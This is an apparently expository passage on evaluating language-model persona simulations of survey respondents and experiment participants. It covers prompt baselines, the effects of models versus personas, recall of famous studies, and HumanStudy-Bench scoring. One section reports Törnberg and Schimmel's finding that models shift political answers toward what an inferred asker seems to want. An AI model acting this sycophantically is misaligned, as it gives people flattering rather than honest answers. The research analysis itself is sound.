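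Many studies measure an effect by dividing the average change in answers by the standard deviation of the changes, which produces a large effect whenever a model shifts all its answers by the same tiny amount. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect of gender was 0.40 on that measure but only 0.10 when measured in human standard deviations. In the retest data, noise alone produced an average effect of about 0.09 on the first measure, and the effect of gender was below that level for seven of the models.

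The researchers combined five comparisons with the human data into a score from 0 to 1: the distributions of answers, their correlations, alpha, group differences, and an indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people, compared with the full human sample, scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that generates artificial answers with realistic distributions and correlations without using a language model, scored 0.82.

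The copula was fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, while the language models were given none, so it can't be used for a completely new questionnaire. The order of the top two also depends on how the score is weighted. When group differences and the indirect effect counted for more, MiniMax-M3 led by 0.80 to 0.70. But for a researcher who already has a few hundred human answers and wants more data with the same structure, the copula is cheaper and about as good. A simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from real ones almost perfectly, so a high score didn't mean that individual simulated employees were convincing.

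### Self-ratings and observer ratings

A persona with a repeatable questionnaire score may not come across as clearly in other tasks. *Stable Personas* tests this with seven models that played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Three wordings described each persona, and each combination ran 50 times. The simulated people described a typical workday and rated their own symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36. Three language models that had not seen the persona then rated the workday descriptions. Five psychologists rated 20 of the same texts, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the rating models (ICC = 0.95).

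| Persona | Self-rating | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low symptoms | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High symptoms | 29.0 | 20.0 |

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-ratings and the wording for only 0.5%, but these figures understate how much the wording matters for some personas. Moderate personas rated themselves 21.1 when the prompt described their symptoms in words and 15.1 when it used numbers on a seven-point scale. For someone simulating people with moderate symptoms, six points out of 36 is a large difference. High personas moved slightly the other way, from 28.2 to 30.1. These opposite shifts partly cancel in the overall effect of wording. The analysis had no separate term for persona-by-wording effects, so the rest goes into the 6.8% that it leaves unexplained. The personas also ranged from almost no symptoms to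 severe ones, and such a wide spread makes any noise look small.

Self-ratings are also an easier test than the workday descriptions. The model has the list of symptoms in its prompt when it fills in the questionnaire, so it can largely repeat them, but to write a description it has to turn them into behaviour. The gap between the two measures was largest without a persona, when the self-ratings indicated moderate symptoms but the descriptions showed almost none.

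In long conversations, self-ratings held steady but observer ratings fell, by an amount that depended on the model. Between turns 6 and 18, observer ratings of high-symptom personas fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas may really have faded, the conversations may have moved to subjects that gave fewer chances to show symptoms, or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Agreement between the raters also fell, from an ICC of 0.83 to 0.69. A study based on interviews or group discussions should therefore measure repeatability in the conversations themselves, at several points and with raters who don't know the persona.

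## Why a single persona prompt cannot separate the model from the persona

In *Stable Personas*, models playing people with moderate ADHD symptoms did not rate themselves much higher than the same models did with no persona. Someone who ran only those personas would probably conclude that the description had produced the symptoms, even though the models gave most of that score without a persona.

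Many evaluations lack this comparison. In these, researchers run one persona prompt on one model, compare the output with human data, and credit or blame either "the model" or "the persona".

### One result, several explanations

The average result of model m with specification s is a sum of four parts:

Y(m, s) = L + M(m) + S(s) + I(m, s)

L is the overall level, averaged over all models and specifications in the comparison. M is how far one model lies above or below that level, averaged over the specifications, and S is how far one specification lies above or below it, averaged over the models. I is the interaction, the extra effect this specification has on this model and not on others. Results also vary randomly between runs, but averaging repeated runs removes this noise.

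The following figures are invented. Two models answer a question about climate worry on a 5-point scale, both with a persona and in the blank condition, where the model gets the task but no role or persona. The overall level is 3.4 in every row.

| Explanation | Model A, blank | Model A, persona | Model B, blank | Model B, persona | What adds 0.4 for model A with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
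| Model A always sounds worried | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | M |
| The persona makes any model sound worried | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | S |
| The persona raises A's answers and lowers B's | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | I |

A study that runs only model A with the persona gets 3.8 in all three cases. This gives it one equation with four unknowns, and more runs would only make the 3.8 more precise. Human data don't distinguish the cases either. If the real public also averages 3.8, the result matches exactly in all three, including the one in which the persona has no effect.

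Liu and colleagues object to this confusion in earlier evaluations. It also prevented Williams and colleagues from confirming that their scale-flipping effect came from the base model.

### When the answer format produces the result

The question format can create a pattern in a model's answers that looks like the opinion of a group. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models without personas on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, covering subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

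People's answers split almost evenly on some of these questions (male or female) and very unevenly on others (whether the person gave birth in the past year). The models' answers hardly reflected this difference. Each pretrained-only model spread its answers to a similar degree on every question, and larger models spread theirs more.

Much of this came from a preference for the letter A, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when A was not the first option. GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population, depending on the order of the two answers to the question about sex.

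To remove these effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options. The pretrained-only models' answers became almost uniform, regardless of the question or the model's size. Chat-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were also closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4's answers resembled people's most, but they were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

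A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to resemble some groups more than others. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on every yes-or-no question. It is then 5 percentage points away from a group that splits 55–45 and 30 points away from one that splits 80–20. The model looks more like the first group, although its answers reflect no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the census data and in several opinion surveys, the more evenly a group answered, the more the models appeared to resemble it.

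The finding offers a simple explanation for a well-known result from Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. They reported that pretrained-only models were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. On the questions in that study, the groups the models seemed to resemble spread their answers most evenly within their categories (income, ideology and religion), while widowed people and those over 65 spread theirs least evenly within their own categories.

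The models in this test are old, and the method relies on first-token probabilities, which are unreliable for chat-trained models. On some opinion questions, three chat-trained Llama models with especially heavy pretraining fit the pattern only after the researchers averaged over option orders. The problem may therefore be smaller in current models, but researchers can easily check for it. For example, if a moderate-voter persona matches real moderates well, the researcher can calculate how well a uniform guess would have matched them.

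### When the treatment changes the imagined situation

In a simulated experiment, the researcher gives the same persona two versions of a prompt and compares the answers. The effects of the model and the persona may not cancel out in this comparison, even though both are the same in each condition. Gui and Toubia (2023) explain why in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*.

Researchers simulated shoppers' decisions on 40 grocery and household products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked 1,000 Americans the same questions. People's purchases fell as the price rose, but the purchases GPT-4o-mini simulated first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

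A possible reason emerged when the researchers used separate prompts to ask the model for details that the scenario left open. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These often go together in real shops, but an experiment should change only the product's price. If the model treats low-priced milk as about to expire, fewer simulated shoppers will buy it, and the result will look like a strange reaction to low prices.

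Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is currently priced at $4" could mean that a researcher set the price to $4 or that the price happened to be $4. The correct answer about what shoppers will do is different in each case, and no model can give both answers to the same prompt. A better model could therefore have the same problem.

Specifying the missing details in the prompt helps only partly and can introduce new errors. Adding demographics improved the simulated demand curve but did not fully correct it. When the prompt also gave the price of a rival to Coca-Cola as $8.26, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but in the prompt it is one of the few facts available. Gui and Toubia call this effect focalism.

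They also added personal attributes in stages. With 14 demographic attributes, the simulated purchase rates were off by an average of 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a measure of how easily the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but with 30 attributes it rose again to 0.193. They added the attributes in only one order, so the rise may have come from the particular attributes they added later rather than the total number.

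Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Their "unblinded" prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Training the model on human answers for other product categories helped far more. The error was 0.134 when both training and testing used the ordinary prompt, and 0.113 when training was combined with unblinding.

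Part of the gain from unblinding may come from the role the prompt assigns. The ordinary prompt tells the model "You, AI, are a customer", while the unblinded one calls it an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Because the role and the information about the experiment change together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers withhold a study's design from human participants so that they don't act as they think the researchers expect. A model given the design may likewise produce the expected result, and once it forecasts a customer's choice from outside, it is no longer simulating a participant in the usual sense.

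#### Testing for a change of person

The persona can also drift. Lin and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about training, but as someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction between the two conversations could then come from the different personas, not just the different coaches.

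One test uses negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment could not change in a real person. In one of its experiments, simulated people with a given age and sex read a statement that favoured one answer to a political question. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked about race, citizenship, party and other characteristics. The answers differed between conditions in most models, sometimes substantially.

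Race is a good control here. Party and ideology are weaker controls because a persuasive statement might slightly change how real people describe their politics. Small samples of answers also differ by chance, so it makes sense to compare the gap between conditions with the gap between two sets of runs from the same condition.

Lin and colleagues then added the simulated people's answers to the persona, using the same answers in both conditions. Answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced the drift. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it in several models, so a longer demographic profile doesn't necessarily make the comparison fairer.

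Drift also affects experiments in which the persona is the treatment. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated person's attitude to risk and found that the preferred colour of a phone case could change too. Stating a colour preference almost eliminated such shifts in five open models, but stating that the person had no preference left shifts above the researchers' threshold in 38% to 76% of test scenarios, depending on the model. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points, even when the models correctly reported that the person had no colour preference. Asking the model to repeat the persona is therefore a poor way to check that only the intended attribute has changed.

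### The blank condition is not neutral

Running the model without a persona prompt shows how much of a result occurs without one. But a chat-trained model given no persona prompt still answers as a character, the assistant, and its answers also depend on who seems to be asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 questions from Pew surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. They varied only a sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

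| Who is asking | Closer to Democrats, range across models |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker introduced themselves as a university researcher studying AI, the figures differed by no more than 5 points from those for an unidentified asker. The models seem to treat an unidentified asker as a researcher anyway. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe this asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models answered 75% of the time that the unidentified asker wanted to hear the answer typical of Democrats, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

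The models may also have taken the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, since it resembles a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but they doubt that it explains everything, because the models that initially leaned furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This evidence is weak because it comes from only six models and because movement is measured from the starting score, which by itself produces some correlation between the two. Their main result, that a model's score without a persona is not a fixed political position, doesn't depend on the explanation.

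If the assistant already answers much like a progressive Democrat, a progressive persona will seem to have little effect and a conservative one a large effect, even if the model plays both equally well. This is because the difference from the blank condition measures how far the persona moves the answers from the assistant's, not how far they are from a neutral point.

When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers moved less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative Republican. The blank condition is therefore still useful as a fixed reference, provided that its wording stays the same and the report doesn't call the result the model's "true" opinion.

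### Recall of published studies

A simulation of a famous experiment can also succeed because the model's training data included descriptions of the experiment. Researchers may then attribute to the persona a result that the model would have produced with any persona.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question a simulation in which pairs of models chose between options and earned points for matching. The models gradually settled on a shared choice, which the original researchers described as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and said players should repeat a choice after a match. The convention could therefore have come from knowledge of such games rather than emerging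 spontaneously, and the output would look the same. But a capable model might also work out the best move from the rules, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it remembers a study.

Models often recognise a study or its aim, but estimates of how often depend on the test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that, across 576 published simulations, six recent models correctly inferred the simulation's aim from its instructions in 65% of cases. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of naming the paper from anonymised materials. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments (17%).

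Recognising a study doesn't necessarily make the simulation more accurate. In *CogGym*, models did not match human answers significantly better on studies whose titles they recalled more closely. The correlations for the three models tested were 0.10 to 0.12, though with this many experiments the true correlation could still be about 0.25. Knowing a result was evidently not enough to reproduce it in *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which compared two tasks on 30 experiments based on classic studies. The best score was 0.847 when models were asked directly for the direction of an effect, but 0.453 when simulated participants had to produce the effect through their own actions.

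A researcher can first show the model the instructions without a persona and ask, in several runs, which study they come from, what it found and how large the effect was. *Machine Spirits* (2026) used this kind of check on an experiment about price bubbles. Several models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, named the paper and its main finding, but none correctly gave the peak price, which was near 1,000. Most guesses were between 100 and 300. If these models produce a bubble in a simulation, it may therefore come from recall, but recall is a less likely explanation if they also get its height right.

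A model that can't name a study may still be recalling it, because it may have absorbed the finding without the title. A stronger test is to change the experiment so that people should behave differently, and to collect human answers to the new version. If the simulated participants still produce the famous result, the model is probably recalling it. New experiments that the model cannot have seen in training are better still. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that changing names and symbols is enough, because the model can still recognise the structure of the game.

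Gui and Toubia advise telling the model what is being randomised, which conflicts with the concern about recall. *The PIMMUR Principles* requires simulated participants to remain unaware of the hypothesis. Which advice to follow depends on the purpose. Any information that improves accuracy is welcome in a forecast, but a hint about the expected result weakens the evidence that simulated participants react to a treatment as people do.

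### When only the prediction matters

Someone who needs a forecast may reasonably ignore where its accuracy comes from. A company that wants to know which package will sell best can use a simulation that has ranked earlier packages correctly, whether those rankings came from the personas, the base model or old market research in the training data. Gui and Toubia cite a study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predicted effects for 70 American experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although the predicted effects were too large. Such predictions can help researchers choose which experiments to run on people.

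Predicting individuals' answers accurately doesn't guarantee predicting the differences between experimental conditions. In a study of 11 behavioural economics experiments that Gui and Toubia also cite, simulations were accurate for individuals but reproduced only about half of those differences.

The source of the accuracy also matters when the model or the population changes. Suppose the company in the climate example uses model A, and its 3.8 matches the real public. When the provider retires model A, the company switches to model B with the same persona. The result stays correct if the persona produced the 3.8, but if model A or its interaction with the persona produced it, the new result is 3.0, and the company won't know the result is wrong unless it collects new human answers. Similarly, if model A returns 3.8 whatever the persona, it will also return 3.8 for a country whose people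 average 2.5.

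## Comparing the same model with and without a persona

To find out whether the 3.8 in the climate example comes from model A or from its persona, a researcher has to run model A and at least one other model, each with and without the persona. Liu and colleagues built HumanStudy-Bench, an open platform, for this kind of comparison. It runs simulated participants through text versions of 12 published experiments and checks whether they show the same effects as the human participants did.

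The team has written two reports on the platform that give different scores for the same models. It posted *HumanStudy-Bench* in February 2026 and *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) in May, and has since revised both. The May report is the better starting point because it scores only effects that later human studies support.

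### Four conditions

The 12 experiments date from 1946 to 2003 and cover individual judgement, strategic games and social psychology. In the anchoring experiment, participants say whether a quantity is above or below a given number and then estimate it. In the trust game, one player decides how much of $10 to send to another, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return.

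The study tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all at temperature 1. Each experiment had as many simulated participants as the original had human ones, for a total of 6,588 per combination of model and condition. The table shows what the model is told about its role in each condition.

| Condition | Description of the participant |
|---|---|
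| Blank | None |
| Role | "You are participating in a psychology experiment as a human participant." |
| Demographics | The role sentence and a short list, such as 21 years old, female, college student |
| Backstory | The role sentence and a paragraph about, for example, Christopher Hernandez, a landscape architect who grows vegetables and plays golf with his brother on Sundays |

Every condition then includes the same task instructions, which are to do what the experimenter asks, use the requested format and be concise. The blank and role conditions therefore differ by a single sentence. The printed backstory template adds instructions to respond as this participant would and to let the answers reflect the background, and it drops the list of age, gender and education, although Liu and colleagues describe the backstory as one more layer on an otherwise identical prompt. The paragraph about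 Hernandez mentions neither his age nor his education. A difference between the demographics and backstory conditions could therefore come from the story, the extra instructions or the missing facts.

In the blank and role conditions, all participants in the same experimental group get the same prompt, so their answers differ only through random sampling. In the other two conditions, their answers can also differ because their descriptions do.

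### A score for the conclusion

The Probability Alignment Score, or PAS, measures how likely it is that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect. The calculation starts with a Bayes factor, Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. If both possibilities have equal odds beforehand, the probability that the effect exists is

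π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

With π_h for the human data and π_a for the simulated data, the score is

PAS = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

The first product is the probability that both groups show the effect, and the second is the probability that neither does.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the false consensus effect: people who make a choice tend to think it more common than people who choose differently do. Lee Ross and colleagues asked 320 Stanford students what they would do in a hypothetical situation and how many of their peers would do the same. The test statistic, F, was 49.1, which gives a Λ of about 100 million and a π_h of almost 1. Suppose a simulation of the study produces an F of only 1.2. Its Λ is then about 0.15, and π_a is 0.15 / 1.15, or 0.13. The score is 1 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13. (The printed example gives about 0.20, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

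This simple version would give a high score to a simulation that found a strong effect in the wrong direction. The actual scores therefore distinguish a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect:

PAS = π_h+ × π_a+ + π_h− × π_a− + π_h0 × π_a0

A strong reversed effect now scores close to 0. In the May report, Liu and colleagues average the test scores for each hypothesis, then the hypothesis scores in each study, then the scores of the 12 studies. An overall PAS of 0.5 means that the simulated and human conclusions should agree on about half of the tests, with every study counting equally. Of the individual scores, 25% were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1, so an overall 0.5 rarely means that each test scored near 0.5.

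### A score for the size of the effect

PAS can be high even when the simulated effect is much too large. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a project that he knows will also affect the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of people said he had caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. In the simulations, the median figures were 95.7% and 0%. The simulated effect was in the right direction, but the gap was 96 percentage points instead of 59.

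The Effect Consistency Score, or ECS, compares the sizes. It uses standardised effects, which for a difference between two averages means the difference divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In its unweighted form, the score is

ECS = ρ × 2σ_a σ_h / (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the simulated and human effects across all tests, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of effects. The correlation is high if the larger effects in people are also the larger ones in the simulation. The fraction drops below 1 if the simulated effects have a different mean or standard deviation from the human effects. Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a simulation doubles each of them. The correlation is 1, but the fraction is 0.44, so the ECS is 0.44.

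The highest ECS in the May report was only 0.292, for GPT-5 Nano in the role condition. The fraction was about 0.96 and the correlation about 0.30, so the effects were roughly the right size overall, but the large ones often appeared in the wrong tests. This is a serious problem for anyone using a simulation to choose which of several messages to try out on people.

Even a repeat of the human experiments wouldn't score 1, because small samples give noisy results. For the February report, Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating pairs of human replications at the original sample sizes, and the average ECS between them was 0.928. For the May report, they compared a single simulated replication with the published effects. This leaves noise on only one side of the comparison, which probably explains most of the ceiling's rise to 0.972. On ECS, the best simulated participants reached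 about 30% of the ceiling in both reports. On PAS, the ceiling in the May report was 0.848 and the best score was 0.589.

Both ECS ceilings treat the originally published effects as the truth, although later studies often found smaller ones. People tend to prefer a sure option when a problem mentions gains and a gamble when it mentions losses. The original size of this framing effect was 1.05, but two later meta-analyses put it at 0.31 and 0.52. A simulation that matched either of them would lose points for being too weak. (The real simulations had a more basic problem, because most of them favoured the sure option under both wordings.)

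Too little variety in the answers can have the opposite effect. If simulated answers have half the human standard deviation, a difference that matches the human one in scale points becomes a standardised effect twice as large. This may be one reason exaggerated effects were more common than weak ones. Among simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size.

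### Separating the model from the backstory

The table shows the PAS of two models in the May report.

| Model | Blank | Backstory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.394 | −0.046 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.515 | 0.589 | +0.074 |
| Gap between the models | 0.075 | 0.195 | 0.120 |

GPT-5 Nano scored 0.075 higher than Claude Haiku in the blank condition and 0.195 higher with backstories. The additional 0.120 is an interaction, because the backstories raised GPT-5 Nano's score by 0.074 and lowered Claude Haiku's by 0.046. Someone who ran only the backstory condition might conclude that GPT-5 Nano is a much better model for simulations, without seeing that most of that gap appears only with the backstories. Averaged over the two models, the backstories raised scores by just 0.014, so reporting only the average would make them seem hardly to matter.

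The standard errors that Liu and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 0.030 for the interaction, so random noise within these runs is unlikely to explain it. But those errors come from resampling the answers of a single run, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of experiments or the wording of the conditions.

Breaking the gap down by type of experiment changes the picture again. Positive numbers mean that GPT-5 Nano scored higher.

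| Type of experiment | Gap, blank | Gap, backstory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgement | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Strategic games | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Social psychology | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

GPT-5 Nano's advantage in the blank condition came entirely from the four strategic games, while most of the interaction came from the other eight experiments. Its overall advantage of 0.075 is therefore no reason to prefer it for simulating social judgements.

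The backstories also changed the ranking of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash was first in the blank condition but fourth with backstories, and GPT OSS 120b rose from last place to fifth. Choosing a model in one condition and then using it in another is therefore risky.

Something besides the character may have changed between the conditions. Running the whole suite on GPT-5 Nano cost $6.45 in the blank condition and $0.40 with backstories, although the backstory prompts were longer. Providers charge for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so GPT-5 Nano may have reasoned much less when it had a backstory. A setting or price may also have differed between the runs. Recording the number of output tokens in each condition would help settle this. The provider also retired Grok 4.1 Fast, so the team used Grok 4.3 instead for the trust game in the backstory condition.

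### What each layer of description adds

Across all ten models, Liu and colleagues measured how much PAS changed with each addition to the prompt. The last two columns show the number of hypotheses, out of 45, on which the average score rose or fell by more than 0.02.

| Addition | Average change | 95% interval | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instruction | −0.017 | −0.049 to 0.012 | 15 | 15 |
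| Demographics | +0.034 | −0.008 to 0.076 | 21 | 12 |
| Backstory | −0.007 | −0.059 to 0.032 | 15 | 11 |

Telling a model to act as a human participant did not reliably improve its score. Adding demographics raised the score in eight of the ten models, and a test across models gives p = 0.010, but the interval in the table includes zero. The test treats the models as a sample and keeps the 12 experiments fixed, so it concerns whether other models would gain on the same experiments. The interval comes from resampling the experiments, so it concerns whether the gain would hold for different ones, which is more relevant to someone planning a new study.

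Half of the gain from demographics only makes up for the loss from the role instruction. The demographics condition scored 0.017 higher than the blank condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. A study that uses the role condition as its baseline will therefore make demographics look about twice as useful as one that uses the blank condition.

The backstories made almost no difference on average because gains on some hypotheses offset losses on others. There was little reason to expect a general improvement. A model wrote the stories from basic facts about each participant and was told to leave out experiments and problem scenarios, so they contain little information about how a person would divide $10 or judge a chairman. Most of the original participants were also university students, so details of a career or a marriage would make a simulated participant less like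 them. The exception is Knobe's study, which recruited people in a New York park.

### Two reports, two answers

The February report covers the same 12 experiments, ten models and four conditions, but gives a different answer for Claude Haiku.

| PAS | May report | February report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, blank | 0.440 | 0.362 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, backstory | 0.394 | 0.418 |
| GPT-5 Nano, blank | 0.515 | 0.359 |
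| GPT-5 Nano, backstory | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Gap between the models, blank | 0.075 | −0.002 |
| Gap between the models, backstory | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| Interaction | 0.120 | 0.028 |

In the February report, backstories helped both models, and most of the interaction disappeared. The two reports agree on whether backstories raised or lowered the score, relative to the blank condition, for only five of the ten models, which is the number expected by chance. Neither report is therefore good evidence about which models benefit from backstories.

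The reports score different sets of hypotheses. For the May report, the team checked each hypothesis against later human studies and dropped those with mixed, contrary or no follow-up evidence. Of the 45 that remained, 21 were supported by a closely matching test, and 24 had support only for the broader effect.

They also combine the scores differently. In the February report, Liu and colleagues averaged the tests on a log-odds scale, which gives great weight to scores close to 0 or 1. If a hypothesis has two tests that score 0.999 and 0.30, the ordinary average is 0.65, but the log-odds method gives 0.95. This choice matters a great deal because more than half of the individual scores are near 0 or 1, so the May report uses ordinary averages.

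The reports reach opposite conclusions about mixing models. In the February report, mixtures of all ten models had an average PAS of 0.327, compared with 0.397 for single models. In the May report, a mixture scored 0.522, and only one single model did better. The team had changed how it built the mixture. At first, it drew a new model for every trial, so one participant's answers could come from several models. Later, it drew one model for each participant. Many of the experiments depend on links between a person's answers, such as their own choice and their estimate of what others would choose, and switching models can break those links. This change probably explains part of the reversal, along with the new scoring. Researchers who combine models should therefore use the same model for all of a simulated participant's answers.

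Some results are similar in both reports. The role instruction lowered PAS slightly, by 0.009 in the February report and 0.017 in the May report. Demographics scored higher than the blank condition, by 0.033 in February and 0.017 in May, though only the February difference was statistically significant. Adding backstories to demographics changed the average by less than 0.01 in both reports. These averages are safer to cite than any one model's score. Citations should include the report's title and version, since both reports have changed since they were first posted.

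### Wording, temperature and recall

Each condition in the main results used one wording, so the team also wrote two paraphrases of the demographics prompt. The team tested these with two models on two experiments, one on anchoring and one on how comfortable students think their peers are with drinking on campus. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest PAS in the May report, in percentage points.

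| Model and experiment | Three wordings of the demographics prompt | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

The conditions mattered more than the wording in every row, but the comparison slightly favours the conditions because their range covers four scores and the wording's covers three. A range of four scores tends to be wider even if all the differences are noise. For Mistral on anchoring, noise could easily explain the gap between 2.4 and 3.2. Changes in wording can also have large effects compared with the average effects of the conditions. A shift of 13.3 points in one experiment moves the 12-study average by 1.1 points, so a rewording that shifted several experiments in the same direction could change the average by more than the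 1.7 points attributed to the role instruction.

For the February report, Liu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 26b at five temperatures from 0.1 to 1. No temperature was best in all four conditions. The model scored higher with backstories than in the blank condition at every temperature, by 0.105 to 0.170.

The test at temperature 1 repeats a configuration from the main results, but the scores differ. In the main results, the backstories raised Gemma's PAS by 0.036, from 0.352 to 0.387. In the temperature test, they raised it by 0.105, from 0.321 to 0.426. The two blank scores differ by about 0.03, roughly ten times the reported standard error of 0.003. Either the standard errors don't include much of the variation between complete reruns, or something else changed. In the May report, the backstories lowered Gemma's score by 0.047. A comparison of conditions therefore needs at least two complete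 runs of each one, preferably on different days.

The last check tested whether the models were relying on recall, since all 12 experiments are famous. The team rewrote two of them, once with new wording and once with generic descriptions in place of names. Averaged over four models, the PAS for Knobe's experiment fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with new wording and 0.916 with generic descriptions. For the trust game, it fell from 0.352 to 0.321 and 0.345, respectively. When the team asked two models to identify the source, DeepSeek recognised Knobe's experiment in every run and GPT OSS 120b in 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. Both usually recognised the trust game but scored poorly on it (0.293 and 0.353).

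Recognizing an experiment is not enough for a model to score well, but recall may still have contributed to the good scores, because the rewritten versions kept the structure of the experiments. None of these tests compared recall across the four conditions. If a persona makes a model less likely to treat a task as a textbook example, some of the measured persona effect could be due to a change in recall.

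### The same comparison on survey questions

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho and colleagues made a simpler comparison using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the records of 2,596 American respondents. Two small open models answered each question for each respondent, once with a plain prompt and once with a persona of up to eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion. The first score is the share of answers that exactly match the respondent's. The second also gives partial credit on ordered scales, so an answer one step away on a four-point scale counts as 0.67.

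| Model and prompt | Exact matches | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.273 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, plain | 0.370 | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, persona | 0.366 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 0.391 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 0.398 | 0.627 |

Personas with eight facts about each respondent made almost no difference to the overall score. The plain prompt contained no information about the respondent, so its score depends mainly on how many people happen to share the model's usual answer.

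The average changes are small, but those on a few questions and in some groups are larger. With personas, Llama's share of exact matches for the 45 people with the least education rose from 0.329 to 0.362, and Qwen's rose from 0.337 to 0.361. Among people with higher education, the share fell slightly for Llama and stayed the same for Qwen. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can distort the answers of small groups, and the match did worsen for some, such as the 27 Buddhists, for whom Qwen's share fell from 0.409 to 0.383. Other small groups improved, though, and with so few people both kinds of change are uncertain. The study also ran each question only once per respondent and prompt, at temperature 0.3, so it can't show how much of the change is random variation between runs.

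Taday Morocho and colleagues attribute the differences to the demographic details alone, but their printed prompts also differ in other ways. The persona prompt, unlike the plain one, tells the model that it is a survey respondent, that it must answer strictly from the persona's point of view, and that it should add no commentary. The comparison therefore tests the role instruction and the demographic details together, and their effects could partly cancel out, as they did on average in HumanStudy-Bench. Adding a condition with the role instruction but no demographic details would separate the two effects.

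### Unchanged scores and irrelevant personas

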